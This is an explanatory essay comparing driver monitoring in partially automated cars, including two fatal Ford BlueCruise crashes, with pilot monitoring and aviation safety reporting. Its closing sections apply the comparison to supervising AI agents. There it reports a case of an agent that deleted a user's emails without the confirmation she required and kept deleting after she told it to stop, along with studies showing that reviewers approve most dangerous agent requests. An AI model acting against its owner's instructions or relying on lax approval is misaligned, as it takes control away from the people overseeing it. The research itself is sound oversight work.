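On 24 February, in San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph when a car ahead of it swerved around a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The Mach-E hit the Honda and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Mach-E nor its driver had braked or steered. The Mach-E's driver had been following directions to a charging station. According to the camera's record, in the last five seconds before the crash he looked mostly at the central screen, in glances of 1 to 1.6 seconds, and looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total.

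The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning. Each glance at the screen was shorter than the two seconds that Mütze considers safe, so that stricter limit would not have produced a warning either, and only a rule that added up the glances could have.

On 3 March, in Philadelphia, the other Mach-E was going 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when it hit two stopped cars, killing their drivers. The NTSB concluded that alcohol had impaired the Ford's driver, that cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and that the driver was probably also distracted by a phone. The camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object held in the same line of sight, so the driver could have used the phone without triggering a warning. Ford had also not designed the camera to detect impairment or drowsiness.

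The forward-facing sensors were also a poor substitute for a crewmate. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles it has never detected moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped vehicles and cause needless braking. This was not in the owner's manual. Automatic emergency braking could in principle respond at that speed, but Ford told investigators it would not expect such systems to detect a vehicle with enough confidence to do so under these conditions. Both drivers were therefore supervising a car that was unlikely to brake for a stopped vehicle, and they had no clear way of knowing this.

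In its final report of March 2026, the NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers' failure to respond, and named overreliance on the automation as an underlying cause of their distraction. For the San Antonio crash, it listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. For the Philadelphia crash, it blamed the driver's speed and Ford's failure to make its speed-limit system work properly with BlueCruise.

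The board, which can recommend changes but not order them, asked Ford to make its monitoring detect when a driver's short glances away from the road add up and when a driver holds a phone in the line of sight. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, since drivers could previously switch the braking off. The board said the federal regulator should require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation.

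These crashes reveal specific flaws, but not how often the camera prevents a crash, because a driver who looks up after a warning and brakes in time does not prompt an investigation. It is also unclear how many of the deaths better monitoring would have prevented. An earlier warning might well have helped the San Antonio driver, who was sober as far as the findings indicate, but the impaired driver in Philadelphia might have looked up and still reacted too slowly.

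### Do warnings restore attention?

Warnings change what drivers do in the next few seconds. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car twice prompted the driver to hold the wheel, and he did so within two seconds each time, but some minutes later he was looking at the screen instead of the road.

In a study published in 2024, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT observed the same thing over a longer period. They lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people for about a month and filmed the drivers. The drivers covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and got 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Nearly all the warnings ended at the first stage because the driver quickly nudged the wheel.

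After the first week, far fewer warnings escalated to a later stage, but drivers also became more likely to be looking away, doing something else or driving with their hands off the wheel around the time of a warning. The drop in escalations came from drivers learning to respond to the warnings more than from learning to supervise the automation.

The group was small and the cars monitored drivers through steering-wheel torque, so the result may not apply fully to cameras. It's harder to fake a look at the road than a nudge of the wheel. But the San Antonio case shows that a driver can also satisfy a camera with very little attention, whether or not that driver had deliberately learned how little it required.

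In the Volvo experiment, reminders kept nearly all the drivers looking at the road, so warnings can bring drivers' eyes back to the road, at least for half an hour on a test track. They do much less to correct a driver's belief that the car is about to brake.

A useful next experiment would be to give drivers identical cars with different warning rules and follow them for several months. Researchers would need to measure long glances away from the road and late responses to real hazards, not just count warnings, because a driver who has learned to satisfy the system can get few warnings without being careful.

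### How the camera compares with a crewmate

A driver monitoring system does only part of what a pilot monitoring is supposed to do:

| Pilot monitoring | Driver monitoring system |
|---|---|
| Can notice that the other pilot has stopped watching | Detects long looks away on every trip |
| Checks the aircraft's path | Does not check the road |
| Looks for errors by the automation | Has no means of detecting them |
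| Says what is wrong, such as "10 knots slow" | Asks the driver to look up or hold the wheel |
| Takes control if the other pilot does not respond | Can slow or stop the car, but only after the driver ignores warnings |

The camera is better than a person at the first task. It doesn't get tired, become absorbed in a conversation about schedules or hesitate to correct a senior colleague. Supporters see this as a large benefit because so many crashes involve driver error. Halin and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed the critical reason for 94% of US crashes to the driver, and say constant monitoring could help avoid most crashes caused by human error.

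That is too optimistic. The 94% includes drivers who were watching the road but went too fast or misjudged a gap. Suppose a car's automation fails 1,000 times. The driver is looking away in 300 of those cases and always fails to act, while drivers who are watching fail to act 10% of the time. Without a camera, 370 failures go uncorrected. A perfect camera that kept every driver watching would reduce this to 100. A camera that kept drivers watching in only half of the 300 cases would leave 235, made up of 150 in which the driver was still looking away and 10% of the other 850. Even the imperfect camera is well worth having, but much of the problem remains.

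Mütze's more fundamental objection is that regulators accept automation that misses hazards because a human will supervise it, then add a camera because humans supervise badly, even though the camera can't show what the human is thinking. Mütze would prefer to stop adding features to partial automation and develop systems that take responsibility for driving. The objection is a good reason not to use cameras to justify ever more capable partial automation, but a much weaker reason to remove them from cars that people already drive.

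Engineers could also combine the driver camera with data about the road. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) compared the direction of a supervisor's head with the positions of vehicles and pedestrians that the car had detected. Seven people took turns acting as the supervisor over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. At a busy junction, the software calculated the share of nearby objects that each person had faced, counting objects at the edge of their vision as half. It classed attention as low on 10 laps and regular on 15.

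A car with such a system could tell the driver "pedestrian on the left" instead of "watch the road", which is much closer to what the pilot monitoring says. But the prototype considered only objects within 15 metres ahead, which a car covers in half a second at 70 mph. The researchers also used a computer to sort the laps into groups, and had no independent measure of attention to check the result against. And because the method depends on what the car has detected, it can reveal that the driver missed a pedestrian the car detected, but not that both missed a stopped lorry.

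### Sharing the steering

Another approach is to give drivers something to do, so that they have less need for a camera to keep them attentive. In shared control, the driver and the system steer at the same time. The system applies a gentle force to the wheel, which the driver can feel and either follow or resist. In a simple version,

force on the wheel = driver's force + K × (angle the system wants − actual angle)

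where K determines how strongly the system insists. If K is small, the system only makes suggestions, and the car will drift if the driver lets go. If K is large, the car can steer itself, and the driver has to push hard to disagree. David Abbink, Mark Mulder and Erwin Boer, who studied such systems at Delft University of Technology, argued in 2012 that the driver should always remain in control but feel continuously what the system is trying to do. This is a more continuous form of help than the co-operative automation Stanton and Marsden recommended, which acts only if the driver does not.

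With a small K, a driver who starts reading a message will soon feel the car wander. The driver also keeps practising, and may feel a steering error before seeing it on the road. Some cars with partial automation, including the Mach-E, already accept small steering corrections without switching off, so their drivers have less reason to hesitate than those in Lee and colleagues' simulator. In a survey of owners by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, people who believed their car's steering cooperated with theirs were less willing to take their hands off the wheel. Survey answers are weak evidence of behaviour, but the difference is in the expected direction.

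Shared steering does little about the failure in the two Ford crashes. A car that has not detected a stopped vehicle applies no force to avoid it, so the wheel feels the same as it does on a clear road. Shared steering might still help indirectly by keeping the driver's eyes on the road. A pedal that pushes back could extend the idea to speed, but it too would give no warning of an obstacle the car had missed.

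A person and an automated system that share control can also work against each other. In April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when the first officer accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew pushed the nose down by hand while the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise it. The aircraft eventually climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The pilots could feel resistance but did not understand its cause in time. Shared control therefore needs a limit on the system's force. UN Regulation 171 already requires that drivers using partial automation be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

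### Why airliners seldom watch pilots' eyes

Airliners rarely have cameras that track pilots' gaze, although the technology has existed for decades. The second pilot already does part of this monitoring, and the right place to look is harder to define for a pilot than for a driver. A driver should nearly always be watching the road, but a pilot may properly be looking at the instruments, a chart, the flight computer or the view outside, depending on the stage of flight. An alarm that sounded after five seconds of looking away would constantly give false warnings in cruise, where a longer look away usually does no harm.

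Gaze is also an incomplete measure of what a pilot understands, as the eye-tracking study of Boeing 747 pilots showed. Pilots' unions have long resisted cameras in the cockpit, fearing that employers or courts would misuse the recordings.

Some Boeing airliners have a simpler monitor. If neither pilot has touched certain controls for a set time, the aircraft displays a prompt, then sounds a warning if neither responds. The system works much like a torque sensor in a steering wheel. Because a pilot can satisfy it by pressing a button, it is better at detecting that both pilots have fallen asleep than that they have stopped monitoring.

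Christophe Lounis and colleagues at the French aerospace university ISAE-SUPAERO built a simulator prototype that tracks how long a pilot has gone without looking at each instrument. If the gap is too long compared with the habits of experienced pilots, a voice reminds the pilot to check that instrument. The reminder is more specific than a car's request to look ahead, but it could easily become a nuisance because a good pilot sometimes has a reason to depart from the usual pattern.

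Air-Guardian, which researchers at MIT announced in 2023, combines eye tracking with shared control. A neural network computes its own flight commands from images of the view ahead. The system compares the parts of the image that most influence the network with where the pilot is looking. The pilot's commands control the aircraft as long as the two roughly match, but the system intervenes if they differ too much. In the researchers' tests, this made flights less risky and more likely to reach their target, and it was especially helpful when a pilot had too much information to handle.

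Unlike a driver-facing camera, Air-Guardian also processes images of the outside world, and it can act before the pilot has ignored a series of warnings. But a difference between where the pilot and the network are attending does not show which of them is right. A pilot who spots an aircraft that the network has missed will look at a part of the image to which the network gives little weight, and the system could then take control away from the pilot. A version for cars would have the same problem when the automation misses a hazard, which is when partial automation most needs a supervisor. Air-Guardian was tested on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft and a small drone, not on a passenger airliner.

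## Who enforces good monitoring and learns from its failures

Airlines learn a great deal about how their pilots fly, even without eye-tracking cameras. Much of this comes from pilots who report their own mistakes, which few would do if every report led to punishment. An airline therefore has to enforce its procedures while keeping pilots willing to admit breaking them.

### Rules, checks and penalties

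In the United States, section 121.544 of the federal airline rules (eCFR, *Subpart T—Flight Operations*) requires a pilot who is at the controls but not flying to monitor according to the airline's manual. The rule leaves the details to the airline, so a pilot who skips a callout in the manual may be breaking federal law as well as company policy.

Check pilots, experienced pilots authorised to test others, assess crews in the simulator and on scheduled flights. A pilot who fails a simulator check cannot carry passengers again until they pass one. FAA inspectors can also ride in the cockpit, and the captain must let them in. The airline can suspend or dismiss a pilot, and the FAA can revoke the pilot's licence. It revoked the licences of both Northwest Flight 188 pilots within a week after they flew past Minneapolis. In 2014 the FAA banned pilots from using phones and laptops for personal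 purposes at the controls at any time during a flight.

These powers work only if check pilots use them. The Flight Safety Foundation's guide warns that check pilots who don't comment on poor monitoring can undo the training. It also advises airlines to look for monitoring procedures that their check pilots are unwilling or unable to enforce, and to consider making those procedures guidance instead. Otherwise pilots may learn to treat other procedures as optional too. Even a strict check pilot sees only a few of a pilot's flights each year, and the pilot is probably more careful than usual on those flights.

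### Four ways to find out what crews do

Airlines use recorded flight data to examine ordinary flights. A recorder on the aircraft stores measurements such as speed, altitude and autopilot mode. The airline copies them after the flight, and software searches them for events outside set limits, such as a steep descent close to the ground. An analyst checks whether each event was real. If the airline wants to know why it happened, a go-between, often from the pilots' union, can ask the crew without giving managers their names. FAA rules generally prevent the agency from using data from approved programmes to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

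Flight data can reveal an error that neither pilot noticed, but not whether the pilot monitoring was watching the instruments. Airlines use the cockpit observers described earlier to check this. Crews can usually refuse an observer, and the observer does not record their names. The observer notes the crew's errors and the problems they had to deal with, such as a late runway change. However, pilots may monitor more carefully when someone is sitting behind them.

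NASA's confidential reporting scheme began after a crash that better sharing of information might have prevented. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

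The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took it over the next year. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes phone the pilot for details, and remove anything that could identify the pilot before adding it to a public database. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has had no other violation in five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes.

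Pilots at many US airlines can also report to their employer. A committee with members from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews each report. If the committee accepts it, the pilot may need more training but is not punished. The committee rejects reports of deliberate violations or of flying drunk. It knows who the pilot is, so it can follow up with them, which NASA cannot do after removing the name.

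These voluntary reports can't measure how often errors happen, because a rise in reports may mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that they trust the scheme more. Pilots also can't report errors they never noticed, which is a serious gap when the subject is poor monitoring.

### From reports to a new procedure

The Flight Safety Foundation's guide draws on cockpit observations and on pilots' reports to NASA and to an airline. It describes errors in altitude changes as among the most common in flight, and therefore recommends the pointing and callouts described earlier as a standard procedure.

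An airline that agrees can write the procedure into its manual, which makes it binding under section 121.544. Check pilots can then test it, and flight data can show whether crews miss fewer altitudes. The flight data are important because crews may not follow even a sensible procedure. Crews on Berman's flights, for example, missed many altitude callouts.

### Controlled airspace and open roads

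Airline crews also get help from people outside the cockpit. Controllers using radar typically keep airliners in cruise at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Before departure, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground share responsibility for planning the flight, including choosing its route and checking the weather. The dispatcher then follows the flight's progress and must cancel or replan it if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot continue safely. The airline must restrict or suspend flights when it knows of hazardous conditions, such as an unsafe runway.

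AVweb's *Autopilots*, an opinion column for pilots, argues that automated driving is harder than automated flying because traffic is closer, people are unpredictable and nobody enforces separation. At 70 mph, a car two seconds behind another is about 63 metres away, and five nautical miles is almost 150 times that distance. On a two-lane road, oncoming cars pass within a few metres, and they can't climb out of the way. A driver can also set off in freezing rain without asking anyone.

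Keeping aircraft apart reduces the harm from poor monitoring, and air traffic controllers catch some of the errors that crews miss. Drivers answer only to the police and the courts. Police officers rarely see a driver take a long glance at a screen, and courts usually get involved only after a crash.

Pilots don't always have this protection. Private pilots flying in clear weather often have to spot and avoid other aircraft themselves. Before a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, a controller had let the helicopter's crew take responsibility for keeping clear of the airliner by sight.

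### What US carmakers have to report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving automation. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules. A crash on a public road is reportable if partial automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and someone died, someone went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The carmaker must report within five days of learning of the crash, and can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

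The 2025 amendment relaxed the reporting rules for partial automation. Carmakers previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, and also had to report crashes in which a vehicle was damaged enough to need towing. Now only makers of conditional and higher automation must report a crash because a vehicle needed towing, and they must also report some crashes that cause only property damage.

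A carmaker can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from federal investigators, according to the NTSB. Both cars could send data to Ford, but the company had not designed its data programmes to detect crashes, and the data did not show whether an airbag had inflated.

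Tesla's cars send back much more data than other carmakers' cars. From July 2021 through December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports on crashes involving partial automation, about 85% of the total. It learned of 83% of those crashes from data sent by the car. Ford filed 35 reports, and nine other carmakers filed fewer than ten each. The NTSB concluded that the database of these reports probably misses crashes.

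These totals are therefore a poor guide to which system is safest. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One learns of 90 from its cars, and the other learns of only 10 from owners. The first will look nine times as dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns against treating the reports as representative. Carmakers also don't have to report how many cars they have sold or how far people drive them, so the reports can't provide a crash rate.

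Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, wants to require any carmaker technically able to receive data from its cars to find and report crashes. That would close a loophole, but it could discourage carmakers from building in the ability. NTSB (2026), a set of letters with the board's recommendations, avoids this problem by asking NHTSA to make automatic crash notification compulsory in all new cars capable of partial automation. The board also asks for standard recordings of when the automation was on and what warnings it gave. But it closes an older recommendation that carmakers report the miles driven with automation on, and none of its new recommendations covers mileage.

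Consumer Reports also objects that carmakers can ask NHTSA to keep their descriptions of crashes confidential. The description is often the most useful part of a report for learning from a crash, much as the pilot's account is in a report to NASA.

### Reporting under UN Regulation 171

Countries that apply UN Regulation 171 rely more on the authority that approved the car. The regulation has a section on monitoring a DCAS once it is in use. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposed version that requires manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences to approval authorities and send periodic reports with specified data. Periodic reports could reveal a problem before it causes a serious crash, if they include events such as drivers overriding the system.

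A car approved in one country may crash in another, so authorities also need to share what they learn. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), governments voted 41 to 0 to add guidance on exchanging information about DCAS incidents through a shared database. The database is for approval authorities, so outside researchers may learn less from it than from NHTSA's public files.

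### The near misses that crash reports leave out

NHTSA's order defines a crash as a physical impact, so carmakers don't have to report near misses. If the driver who swerved around the stopped Honda in San Antonio had been using partial automation that failed to detect it, the maker of that driver's car would not have had to report the failure.

If a system fails to detect a stopped vehicle 1,000 times and drivers prevent a collision in 990 of those cases, crash reports will include at most ten of the failures. Recording the other 990 as well would reveal the fault much sooner and show that drivers prevented a collision 99% of the time, which nobody can work out from the crashes alone.

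Cars have partial counterparts to aviation's four sources:

| In aviation | Closest counterpart for partial automation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-data review | Data that cars send to the carmaker | An agreed list of events to look for, and outside review |
| Cockpit observers | Studies that film volunteers in their cars | Regular observation of many drivers |
| Reports to NASA | Complaints to NHTSA | A reason for drivers to report their own mistakes |
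| Reports to the airline | Messages to the carmaker | A committee that includes the regulator |

In 2023, for example, Tesla began letting drivers record a voice message after taking over from its Full Self-Driving software. The driver can explain what went wrong while still remembering it, as a pilot would in a report. But the message goes to Tesla, and no outsider has to review it.

A carmaker could also search its data for hard braking or sudden steering by the driver while the automation was on. Many of these events would be harmless, such as a driver braking late for an exit, so analysts would have to check samples against video. This search would also miss cases in which the driver did nothing and another road user got out of the way.

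### Fixing a fleet by software update

Carmakers have one advantage over airlines: they can change how the automation behaves in a whole fleet within days or weeks. In early 2022, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars whose software let them roll slowly through stop signs, and it removed the feature with an over-the-air update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes caused by the feature, so a regulator can sometimes get a defect fixed before it causes a crash.

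A software update works well for correcting the car's behaviour, but it is less certain to change how drivers respond, as the inquiry into Tesla's 2023 recall suggests. An airline that changes a procedure can train its pilots and check that they follow it, but a carmaker usually sends owners a note they may not read.

### Fleets as employers

A company that employs drivers could do much of what an airline does. It could ban partial automation in roadworks, cancel trips in bad weather, and take a driver off the road for ignoring attention warnings. US rules already prohibit commercial truck and bus drivers from using hand-held phones, and their employers can be fined for allowing it.

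Trials in ordinary commercial vehicles suggest that employer supervision can change how people drive. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech studied two trucking companies that installed cameras to save video after events such as hard braking. Managers then reviewed the videos with drivers. The rate of safety-related events fell by more than a third at one company and about half at the other. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

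A trial published in 2017 by Jennifer Bell and colleagues at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health included a control group of commercial drivers who got no feedback. Drivers who got only a warning light in the vehicle when they drove harshly improved no more than the control group. When supervisors also coached drivers using video, risky driving fell significantly more. The drivers were not supervising partial automation, but the result suggests that an attention alarm may work better if someone later discusses the lapses with the driver.

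An employer has to use the information it collects. Uber had a camera facing the operator in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg, but its managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Employers can also discourage good monitoring. The Flight Safety Foundation's guide warns airlines about company messages that make punctuality compete with monitoring, and a delivery firm with tight schedules could easily send its drivers the same message.

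### Why carmakers share less than airlines

Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, argues in *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?* that airlines share safety lessons because they don't compete on safety. Airlines don't advertise themselves as the safest, he says, and "anybody's accident is everybody's accident", since one crash can frighten passengers away from flying in general. Carmakers do advertise safety, and Hart doubts they will share lessons as freely. He acknowledges that this competition also gets people to buy safer cars.

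Hart cites an 80% fall in the US airline fatality rate since the mid-1990s as evidence of what voluntary collaboration can achieve, but he gives collaboration too much credit, because training and terrain warnings also improved over that period. His argument about incentives is stronger, and the TWA crash shows what can happen when a warning isn't shared outside one company.

Liability is another obstacle, which Hart does not discuss. If a carmaker describes a fault to its competitors, the description may later be used against it in court. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which Autopilot was on. Verdicts that large give carmakers a reason to keep quiet, although lawsuits can also force them to release data they would not otherwise have shared. Under US law, some of the safety information that airlines submit voluntarily is protected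 from public release, and carmakers would probably want similar protection.

Hart does raise privacy and who may use data from a car's recorder. Drivers have good reason to worry. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling data on drivers' locations and driving habits without proper consent, and said that insurers had used such data to set prices. A driver who expects such data to raise their premium has little reason to agree to a camera recording or report a lapse. Airlines faced a similar problem with flight data, so they limited who could learn the pilot's name and how they could use it.

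Some carmakers already share data despite these obstacles. Nine of them, including Ford, General Motors and Toyota but not Tesla, took part in a study with NHTSA through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety. The study found that 54% of their 2023 models had steering that could keep the car centred in its lane. Data on which equipment cars have is much less sensitive than data on how it fails, but the partnership could try sharing failures next, using descriptions that leave out the brand and the driver. A description such as "At night, above 65 mph, the car did not react to a stopped vehicle" would be enough for other carmakers to know what to test.

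## What the comparison implies for people who supervise other AI systems

Programmers, doctors and office workers now supervise AI systems too. Some of these systems wait for approval before they act, a safeguard that drivers lack.

### Lessons from aviation for AI assistants

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), by the Microsoft researchers Sellen and Horvitz, applies four lessons from aviation to AI assistants that write text and code. Three are Bainbridge's points about fading attention, difficult takeovers and lost skills. The fourth is that people tend to accept a machine's output without question, much as junior crew used to defer to captains. Their example of such deference is the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, where the KLM captain's crew were reluctant to challenge him.

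Some researchers advise designers to keep people involved in the work, show how confident the system is in its output, and consider having the AI check the person's work instead, as a spelling checker does. They also suggest using records of how people use a product to measure over-reliance.

The name "co-pilot" suggests a helper that a human pilot directs, which suited the assistants of 2023. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. It is more like the pilot flying, and the person becomes the pilot monitoring, so the lesson about attention applies even more strongly. Sellen and Horvitz want a human to stay in charge and accountable, but acknowledge that human oversight doesn't always lead to better outcomes.

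### Which actions can wait, and which can a person judge?

It helps to sort jobs supervising AI systems by whether the AI's action can wait until a person has checked it, and whether that person can judge it without running further tests or relying on the AI's explanation.

| Case | Does the action wait? | Can the supervisor judge it unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot in cruise | No, but there are usually minutes to correct an error | Mostly, from the instruments |
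| Partial automation in a car | No | Often, if the driver is watching |
| Coding agent asking to run a command | Yes | Sometimes |
| Large code change awaiting review | Yes | Only in part |
| AI acne prescription in Utah, first 100 patients | Yes | Largely, since the reviewer is a physician |
| Later AI acne prescriptions in Utah | No | Largely, but only afterwards |
| Agent deleting emails without asking | No | Yes |

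If an AI system waits for its supervisor before acting, the supervisor no longer has to respond within a time limit. But the extra time helps little if the supervisor can't tell whether the action is right.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a real case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. She saw that the deletions were wrong and told it to stop, but it continued. If an agent deletes five messages a second and its owner takes 30 seconds to notice and shut it down, it will delete 150 messages. A separate program that blocked deletions until the owner approved them would have been much safer than an instruction to the agent.

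### Staged checks on AI prescribing in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI prescribing under temporary exemptions from state rules. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot by Nolla Health, whose app prescribes topical acne treatments to adults. The system chooses from preapproved treatments and does not handle severe acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample.

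Airlines similarly start new pilots with a training captain and later check them only occasionally. But the early stages in Utah are too small to reliably reveal rare errors. If the system made a dangerous choice once in 200 prescriptions, there would be a 61% chance that the first 100 contained none, and an 8% chance that the first 500 did. After those stages, a weekly sample can reveal errors that the system makes often, but it doesn't protect patients whose prescriptions aren't sampled. This risk is sensible to accept for topical acne treatments, because a patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates the skin.

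Another Utah pilot program, for renewing psychiatric medicines, sets thresholds for how often clinicians must agree with the AI. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, a clinician reviews each of the first 250 requests before it goes to the pharmacy, and agreement must exceed 98% for the program to continue. Clinicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions are sent, with a threshold of 99%. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. That might fall short of the psychiatric program's thresholds, although a disagreement about acne cream usually matters less than one about psychiatric medicine.

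Agreement is a good measure only if the clinicians check carefully. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases, and a clinician who has already seen its answer notices a third of those errors. The two will disagree in only 1.7% of cases, so the system will pass the 98% test. The figure would be more trustworthy if clinicians made their own decision before seeing the system's answer, for the same reason that hiding the first inspector's marks kept the second one searching.

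The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected to AI refills because each refill requires a doctor to reassess the dose, side effects and possible drug interactions. Without that reassessment, it warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's concern isn't limited to acne cream, since the state's earlier refill pilot, run by the company Doctronic, covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Doctors were still reviewing that system's decisions when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* appeared. In the first five months of results, the system generally agreed with physicians, but the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians.

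The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm that the system's output causes. With partial driving automation, by contrast, the driver is responsible for monitoring.

### How often people approve without checking

A coding agent runs commands on the programmer's computer and may ask permission before each one that could do damage, so a programmer may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most commands are safe. If 1% were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The same users reject 39% of the agent's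 plans. Some users probably just changed their minds, but the rejections still suggest that people read a request when it gives them a real choice.

Planting an error is a better test of whether people are checking. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check built by Anthropic blocked 89% of the same commands.

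The testers would also have added little to the automated check. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, which would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their misses had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

Anthropic sells the product and used the study to justify making the automated check the default for many users in August 2026. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the test. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Even so, anyone reading the requests should have refused far more than one in seven of the clearly dangerous commands.

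In Yan's experiment, people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed, on average, 40% of those seven. This somewhat overstates the problem, because one of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed and many users would welcome. Without the call, the figure is 32%.

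Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions that the agent submitted for approval. A flight crew's briefing before take-off helps because the crew makes decisions in advance, but by choosing "ask", these people mostly postponed theirs. Yan assigned some later recruits to this group without randomisation, so the comparison between the groups is less reliable than the figures for each group.

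Better information can help supervisors catch unsafe requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory study in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a short, conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original restrictions and how earlier steps related to the request approved 24%, but their median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the short prompt. At that speed, 200 requests would take almost two hours of a programmer's day.

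| Study and type of approval | Bad requests per person | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission requests | 1 in a whole session | 14% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest information | 6 of 12 | 76% |

Reviewers did worst where bad requests were rarest, as signal detection theory predicts. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to rarity alone. But dangerous requests are rare in real work, so I expect a programmer's performance to be closer to the first row than the last.

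### Whether reviewers can judge finished work

Reviewers can also miss errors even when they work hard to find them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied substantially. Looking was not enough for them, just as it was not enough for the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle until they hit it.

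A full record of the agent's work doesn't solve this problem. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps. Summaries were shorter but could hide the errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which 17 developers said they spot-checked agents' work instead of reviewing all of it.

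The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Experts may be considerably better at supervising AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. Among the nine that found it, the bias was much weaker in studies that also tested experts this way. Many of the remaining studies used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's advice. A physician reviewing acne prescriptions may therefore be much better at catching an AI's mistakes than Anthropic's testers were.

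Other AI systems can help with the checking. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best reviewer caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93 because they did not all miss the same errors. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and pooling every system's output could produce many of them.

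### What the EU requires of human overseers

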